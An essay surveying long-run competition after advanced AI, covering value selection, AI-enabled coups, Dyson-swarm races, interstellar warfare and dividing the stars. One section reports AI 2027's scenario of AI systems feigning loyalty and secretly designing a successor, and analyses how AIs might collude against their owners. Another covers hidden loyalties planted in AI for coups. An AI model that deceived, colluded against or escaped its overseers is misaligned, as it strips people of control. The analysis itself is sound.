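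In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argues that natural selection favors patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors earn higher returns and end up with more of the wealth, whatever they plan to do with it. Similarly, the people who care most about what happens in a thousand years will do the most to influence it.

Christiano accepts that history doesn't look like this. Animals and people seldom plan so far ahead, and they can't pass on their values intact. Parents have children who disagree with them, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, who slowly pull it back toward everyone else's values. AI systems that planned well and copied their goals exactly would have neither problem. Christiano later named a related idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). As Carlsmith explains it, the assumption is that good values carry no built-in disadvantage,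 because people who hold them can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals.

However, waiting helps B only if it can eventually spend more safely. If B reinvests 30% for 500 years and then begins to spend more while A goes on as before, it will only have delayed losing ground by 500 years. Spending more might become safe if defense became very easy, the powers agreed to stop competing, or there was nothing left to compete for.

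B must also still want the art when that time comes. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that the argument assumes people will build AI with stable values before competition has changed those values much, and that such AI can survive against rivals with less careful designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to advanced AI. He thought people would probably handle this, but he put the chance above 50%, not as high as 90%.

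Even if competition favors patient groups, those groups may not have good values. Crawford points out that religious and political fanatics can also care intensely about the distant future. In one of Crawford's examples, 1% of the population is patient and has good values, 0.2% are fanatics, and the rest care mainly about the present. Their values spread at rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1, respectively. The group with good values grows to just over 20% of the population, then shrinks as the fanatics take over. Crawford made up these rates and doubts that any fanatical group would keep such an advantage forever. But the example shows that selection for patience doesn't determine which patient group will win.

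### What it costs to hold one's values

Much of this disagreement is about whether a power's values set it back once or every year. Suppose two powers start out equal and one grows by 3% a year. The other would grow just as fast if its values didn't set it back.

| Cost of the second power's values | Its share after 500 years | Its share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its resources, once | 47% | 47% |
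| 0.01 points of growth each year | 49% | 48% |
| 0.1 points of growth each year | 38% | 27% |
| 0.5 points of growth each year | 8% | 0.8% |

Pessimists have to assume that holding good values slows a power's growth noticeably and keeps doing so for centuries. Optimists can accept a large loss from good values if it happens only once, and a yearly loss if it is tiny or if competition ends soon enough.

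Some costs should shrink relative to output as the economy grows. If keeping a fixed population comfortable takes 10% of output today, it will take only about 0.5% after a century of 3% growth. A power that cared about its people could then compete almost as well as one that didn't. But if the people expected their living standards to rise with the economy, the cost would stay at 10%.

Carlsmith lists other disadvantages that might last. A power may refuse to lie or to exploit anyone while its rivals do both. It may also take time to reflect before acting, or use resources to make sure that its AI systems keep their values, while its rivals do neither. A power can choose to live with these disadvantages, but the economist Robin Hanson warns in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that those who make such a choice must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behavior.

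How bad this would be depends on what survives competition. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that human values came from fierce competition, which suggests that more competition might not destroy everything people care about. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* objects that a sufficiently strategic AI could work out when to cooperate without feeling any friendship. Carlsmith thinks consciousness might survive if all intelligent minds that can reflect on themselves are conscious, but he is less hopeful about pleasure and kindness to the weak.

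### Could the powers limit competition?

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent actors, and a strong advantage for defenders. A lasting balance rules out a world government, so the powers in it would need one of the other two.

Coordination can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of fishing licenses and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, and each fisher moved over by one every day. Nobody outside the group had to enforce the rules. Powers could similarly agree to limit how much they reinvest or how they modify their AI systems, but cheating would be much harder to detect than a fisher using the wrong spot.

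A strong defense could let a power ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them. A power with a secure territory could likewise consume as much as it wanted and grow slowly. However, its defense would have to hold against rivals that might eventually be hundreds of times larger.

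Assadi uses these conditions to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future if the balance lasts. Suppose good coordination has a 50% chance, and defense has a 40% chance of being strong enough if coordination fails. The chance that neither protects the powers is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so an evolutionary future is at least that likely. It could be more likely, because the powers might have the means to avoid it and still not use them.

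Limiting competition has its own dangers. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing locust-like agents from arising or becoming powerful, but fears that the controls could lead to tyranny or stagnation. A balance offers some protection, since no single power could impose its idea of acceptable values on all the others.

### Coups

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered, whereas AI systems in their place might have obeyed.

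In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, whom AI could replace. A head of state could openly build an army of AI systems that obeyed only the head of state. A company executive or official could secretly train systems to serve them while appearing to serve the government. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover that nobody else could match.

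A coup doesn't necessarily end a balance. The state would still have its weapons and its rivals, much as China remained a power when its leaders changed, but its values could change suddenly. The new ruler might then be very hard to remove, because later plotters would face machines that obey the ruler.

Having several powers limits the damage from coups if coups in different countries are independent. Suppose each of three powers has a 0.5% chance of a coup each year. Over a century, the chance that at least one suffers a coup is about 78%, but the chance that all three do is only about 6%. A single world government with the same yearly risk would have a 39% chance of a coup over the century. The advantage would disappear if all three powers bought their AI from one company, because one person could seize all of them through a single hidden loyalty in the AI.

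Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. Military competition could weaken these safeguards. A power that made its AI wait for human approval might react more slowly than a rival that didn't, and each government might remove the checks on its own forces out of fear of the other.

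### AI systems that serve neither side

If a government's AI secretly had goals of its own, the government might not realize it had lost control. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe such a case in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AI systems both pretend to be loyal while negotiating a peace treaty. They then design a joint successor, which the governments expect to enforce the treaty but which actually serves the AI systems' goals. The scenario illustrates the danger of letting AI systems negotiate treaties, but it isn't evidence that such a deception will happen.

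Other writers hope that several AI systems would keep one another in check. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI takes over the world, humanity has a 10% chance of a good result, but if there are many, about a tenth of them should share those values. People could also join a coalition and tip the balance between evenly matched AI systems, as middle powers could between two leading states.

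This argument needs more than one AI to survive the early period. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when that happens, in which the first AI attacks as soon as it can and the second tries to prepare a defense in time. The second survives only if

attack time > lag + defense time.

If the second AI is three months behind the first, roughly the lag of the best open-weight models in December 2026, and needs one month to prepare its defense, it survives only if an attack takes more than four months. This result comes from a deliberately simple model in which the two AIs cannot make a deal and a finished defense always works.

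Surviving AI systems might still fight one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a casualty of a long conflict between such systems, but they tentatively prefer several AI systems to one.

Collusion threatens mutual checks more directly. Millidge expects rivals to band together against anyone who tries to take over, as weaker states sometimes do. But AI systems that can form a coalition against an ambitious AI can also form one against their owners. If nine in ten of these systems have goals that conflict with humanity's, they might find it easiest to agree to divide the world among themselves.

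Distrust between AI systems could keep them from plotting together against their owners. Suppose two systems could each gain half the world by betraying their owners together, and the plot would succeed 80% of the time if neither exposed it. Each could then expect to gain 40% of the world. If each thought there was an even chance that the other would expose the plot, this would fall to 20%. Owners could encourage exposure by promising a reward, but the AI would have to trust them to keep the promise once the danger had passed. AI systems that could inspect each other's goals might trust each other more than they trusted people.

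The number of AI systems matters less than how independent they are. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If they all succeed or all fail together because they were trained with the same methods, the chance is only 10%. Rivals that copy the leader's techniques, or train their models on its outputs, help keep the powers equal. But this copying also makes their AI systems more similar, and therefore probably less reliable as checks on one another.

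## Space settlement and the first division of resources

Powers that compete on one planet eventually run short of room and energy, and space offers vastly more of both. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a power that captured most of the rest would be far more powerful than any rival that stayed on Earth. But if several powers each secured a share of the energy from the sun or other stars, conquest across the distances between them might take so many resources that they stayed separate forever.

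### The race for the sun's energy

Davidson's essay for Forethought describes two ways a race into space could go. Countries might take resources in proportion to their economies, so that a country with 60% of world output got 60% of the sunlight. This would not increase its dominance, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. For example, a country that produced 90% of world output thanks to better technology could take 90% of the solar system before the others caught up. Alternatively, the race might be winner-take-all, and a country with 60% of output might end up with nearly all the resources. Davidson doesn't try to settle which is more likely.

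The answer depends heavily on how fast the equipment can multiply. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. The first collectors power the mining and manufacturing of more, so the swarm grows exponentially until it catches all the light. Suppose two powers build swarms that double equally fast, one starts earlier, and neither interferes with the other. When no sunlight is left to claim, the leader has the following share:

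| Swarms double every | Leader started 3 months earlier | Leader started 1 year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 51% | 53% |
| year | 54% | 67% |
| 3 months | 67% | 94% |
| month | 89% | 99.98% |

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg made the best-known estimate of the timing in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They imagined taking Mercury apart for material and assumed that each collector would take five years to build. In their scenario, construction would take about 36 years. Mining would take 31 of those years and would produce 99% of the material in its last four.

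In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone (2025) reworked their model. Stone points out that it does not account for refining the material, but also thinks that five years per collector is far too slow for advanced robots. He or she expects builders to use asteroids and to need 20 to 60 years, a range the paper describes as a subjective opinion. A commenter calculates that a million-ton factory that doubled every month could process all of Mercury in about four years, if it could get rid of the heat. The shares depend on the doubling time, and these estimates differ on it.

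Catching up might be very expensive for a late starter. In Stone's model, an initial investment grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that noticed a $500 million project after four years would need to invest $40 billion to match it. The same commenter replies that such a gap won't arise, because everybody with the technology will know that waiting a year would be disastrous. That is plausible if the powers can see each other's preparations. But if swarms doubled every month, the powers would have to start within weeks of one another to end up roughly equal.

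Stone gives about a 20% chance that somebody could hide the early stages, for instance by claiming that the collectors only powered an asteroid mine. Another commenter finds this hard to believe, because today's space industry is as far from a self-replicating factory as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern battery plant. Closing that gap would take a project larger than the Apollo program. AI might let a country do much of the research in secret, but its rivals would still see the launches.

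The powers might also interfere with one another. A collector closer to the sun shades those behind it, and at half the distance the same area of collectors blocks four times as much light. Each power would therefore want to build closer to the sun than the others, until the heat became too great. The first power to build in space might try to stop the others from launching. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds that filling Earth's orbit with debris would be a poor way to do this, since rockets could carry shielding, and the added weight would be large but manageable. It leaves open whether a first mover could find a better way to stop launches.

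All this matters less if one power becomes dominant before the contest reaches space. In a comment on Stone's essay, Davidson guesses that economies can grow enough on Earth for that to happen.

A power that controlled the sun could soon try to claim the rest of the reachable universe. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 99% of the speed of light carries as much kinetic energy as the sun emits in about 14 billionths of a second. Sending one to each of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars would take about 24 minutes of the sun's output, ignoring waste and the fuel needed to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launching probes to all the galaxies within reach would take six hours, the figure in their paper's title.

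A rival that set out without a swarm would be at a disadvantage. Stone describes a ship to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, that relies on lasers near the Earth to speed up and later slow down. A power that controlled the sun could block the lasers, and the ship would fly past its destination. Several powers are therefore likely to settle the stars only if they first share the sun.

### War between galaxies

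Suppose the powers do share space, and their descendants fill different galaxies. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, considers a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side is technologically mature and can use the energy of its whole galaxy, but neither can travel faster than light. The attacker's main weapons are lasers, projectiles and invasion fleets.

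**Lasers** would give no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam. Millidge supposes that a galaxy could deliver 10<sup>35</sup> watts to a single target, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But focusing the beam would take a much larger array than the thousands of kilometers Millidge suggests. By Millidge's own figures, a telescope would have to be 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the sun to make out a kilometer in Andromeda. The same optics apply to lasers, so hitting a target 300 kilometers wide at that distance would require an array about 50 million kilometers across. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also raises this problem, though its estimate of the size needed is thousands of times higher.

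Aiming would be harder than focusing. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could still hit stars and planets, which move predictably. But a space habitat might have changed its speed by 100 meters per second just after the light left. If nothing else altered its course, it could be 1.7 light-years from where the attacker expected it. A beam wide enough to cover that region would be only about a tenth as strong as sunlight on the Earth. But if the habitat changed its speed by only 1 meter per second, the attacker could cover the smaller region with a beam almost a thousand times as strong as sunlight.

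Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light can destroy a target without explosives, and they can correct their aim as they approach. The light from their launch reaches the target before they do, and how much warning this gives depends on their speed and the distance.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per kilogram, compared with 90% | Longest warning from 2.5 million light-years | Longest warning from 10 light-years |
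|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 280,000 years | 13 months |
| 99% | 4.7 times | 25,000 years | 37 days |
| 99.9% | 17 times | 2,500 years | 4 days |
| 99.99% | 54 times | 250 years | 9 hours |

The defender gets this much warning only if it sees the launch. An attacker could make its projectiles cold and dark, but they would hit dust near the edge of the galaxy, which might reveal them. Millidge thinks this contest favors the defender but isn't certain.

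Once the defender has found a projectile, it only has to push it off course, since space is so empty that a projectile that misses will probably never hit anything. According to the critique, this is harder than it sounds. In its example, lasers need about 10<sup>20</sup> joules to deflect a million-ton projectile from a light-hour away. But at 90% of light speed, that projectile carries about a million times as much energy, so the example supports Millidge. The attacker could narrow this gap by breaking each projectile into many pieces that swerve at random, and by aiming at the defender's lasers first.

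**Invasion fleets** have to stop when they arrive, and those that brake with rockets must carry the fuel to do it. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at 10% of light speed, stopping from that same speed takes 1.7 tons of fuel for every ton that arrives. Stopping from 50% of light speed takes about 240 tons, and from 90% about 2.5 million. The slowest of these ships needs the least fuel but would take 25 million years to get there. A magnetic sail could brake without fuel by dragging against the thin gas between the stars, but it would glow, and a rocket would point its exhaust straight at the defenders. With either method, the defenders might be able to watch the fleet slow down for thousands of years. The fleet would then have to fight an entire galaxy's industry with only what it had brought.

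An attacker also has to wait five million years to learn whether its first shot worked, and by then the defender may have rebuilt. The attacker could have used the same resources at home. Millidge concludes that a civilization that only wanted to make as much of something as possible would make more by leaving its neighbors alone. Wiblin, who presented the argument for 80,000 Hours, adds that even an attacker with an ideological goal might achieve it with fewer resources by trading.

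The expansion of the universe will eventually carry most galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. The yearly risk that a power in one of them conquers a power in another will then be zero, which is the surest way for a balance to last. Galaxies that gravity holds together, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, would remain within reach of each other.

### Closer neighbors and softer targets

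Powers from Earth would first have to survive at much shorter distances. Millidge expects defenders to have only a small advantage between neighboring stars. At 10 light-years, the attacker's information is 20 years old when its beam arrives, and a habitat that changed its speed by 100 meters per second has moved at most 63 million kilometers from its expected position. If the attacker spread a single star's output over the whole area where the habitat could be, the beam would still be more than 20 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. To escape the beam, the habitat would have to move much faster or change course more often.

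Stone guesses that between two stars with complete swarms, a defender needs about a fifth of the attacker's resources, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. If two powers hold all the resources between them, the weaker is safe with about 17% of the total on the first figure, or 5% on the second. In the race for sunlight, a follower that started a year late would get 33% if swarms doubled every year, and would be safe on either figure. If swarms doubled every month, a follower that started three months late would get 11% and be safe only on the second figure, and one that started a year late would be nearly helpless. So whether defense preserves a balance in space depends partly on how unevenly the race divides resources.

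Defenders would be weakest at the beginning of settlement. Stone expects ships arriving at a new star to find attack much easier than defense until one side has built a basic swarm, which might take 20 years. Before anyone leaves the solar system, all the powers will be close enough for light to travel between them in hours, and most of their people will live on one planet. Stone thinks that about 70% of the long-term future will be decided on Earth and 30% in the contest for the sun, leaving almost nothing for later interstellar contests.

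Large energy collectors are also easy to find and hit because they have to stay near a star. Millidge recommends treating them as expendable and scattering everything important among billions of moving habitats. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* makes a related argument about Earth orbit, where constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage toward defense. But scattering wastes energy and slows down any mind whose parts have to communicate. A power that stayed concentrated would probably grow faster until somebody attacked it, so long competition might favor the powers that are easiest to destroy.

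In *Colder Wars*, the writer Gwern argues that attackers have the advantage in space. An asteroid moving at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after defenders first saw it. Blowing it up wouldn't help, because the fragments would keep coming. The asteroid could also carry lasers to shoot at the defenses, and the lasers would only have to survive until impact. Accelerating Halley's Comet to half the speed of light would take two to three hours of the sun's output, which is feasible for a power with a Dyson swarm. Gwern also imagines using a moon, but accelerating one as heavy as Neptune's moon Triton to that speed would take about 25,000 years of the sun's output.

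Gwern and Millidge disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gwern is mostly discussing attacks on planets, and Millidge agrees that planets are extremely vulnerable. Gwern's more troubling argument is that deterrence could fail because an attacker could throw an asteroid from the outskirts of the victim's own solar system, leaving nothing to show who did it. A fleet hidden in deep space might survive to retaliate, but it would need to know whom to attack. The culprit would be obvious if there were only two powers, but with ten the victim might punish the wrong one, so more powers would make deterrence less reliable.

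The argument that conquest isn't worthwhile also doesn't apply to someone who wants only to destroy. One speculative weapon is vacuum decay, a change in the structure of space itself that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Stone supposes that one in a million star systems might try to trigger something like this. If people settled a billion systems, about a thousand would try, though all would fail if the laws of physics don't allow it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered deliberately. If it can, a balance among many independent systems probably can't last, however well each can defend its territory.

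### Who gets the stars

If defense is easy at technological maturity, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely, as MacAskill argues in his writing for Forethought. Owners might trade or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

That would protect the borders between powers better than it would keep each power united. *A nightwatchman on every probe* reports Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Even at the speed of light, a message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a power's distant colonies might become independent even if no outsider could conquer them. Identical AI governors might hold a much larger territory together, but if they didn't, there would be far more powers than at the start.

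MacAskill considers three ways to allocate star systems. Under **finders-keepers**, whoever arrives first owns the system, which favors whichever power is strongest when settlement begins. It also rewards wasting energy on speed. A probe traveling at 99.9% of light speed takes three and a half times the energy of one traveling at 99%. It crosses the Milky Way only about 900 years sooner in a journey of roughly 100,000 years, but the slower probe would find every system already occupied.

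If space resources were auctioned, no power would have to race for them, but the richest at the time could buy the most. A power that held 90% of the world's wealth because of a temporary lead in technology could make that lead permanent, just as it could if resources were divided in proportion to the size of each economy. Sharing the proceeds would give the losers something, but everything on Earth is worth very little compared with the stars, so a fair price would have to include a share of the stars themselves.

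**Negotiated shares** could protect weaker powers, especially if the powers agreed before they knew who would win the race. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of ending up with 99% of the resources or 1%, and each values every doubling of its share equally. Either would accept a guaranteed 10% instead of the gamble, so both would much prefer an even split. A power that cared only about the total amount it controlled would be indifferent between the gamble and a guaranteed half. Once one side was clearly ahead, it would have much less reason to share. MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure can produce a bad result if the principle is mistaken, and here the result might be permanent.

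Present law is closer to letting whoever gets to resources first keep them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but American law lets companies keep what they mine from asteroids. Stone notes that nothing prohibits building a Dyson swarm. According to Georgia Tech, the treaty also leaves important terms such as "due regard" undefined, and a country might take effective control of a valuable site by claiming to protect its scientific work there.

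Governments may not want to negotiate over the stars while settling them still sounds like science fiction. *How to make the future better*, another Forethought essay, suggests agreements that take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. This could make it easier for governments to sign early, while nobody knows who will benefit. But the agreement would have to take effect early enough. If the space economy doubled every month, it would grow from 1% to 100% of the size of Earth's in less than seven months.

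Any division would also need enforcement, and a court in one galaxy would need millions of years to punish a violation in another. The nightwatchman essay from Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry an AI able to overpower anyone in the colony the probe founds. The colonies could mostly govern themselves, but none could break away and defend itself, so together they would form a singleton.
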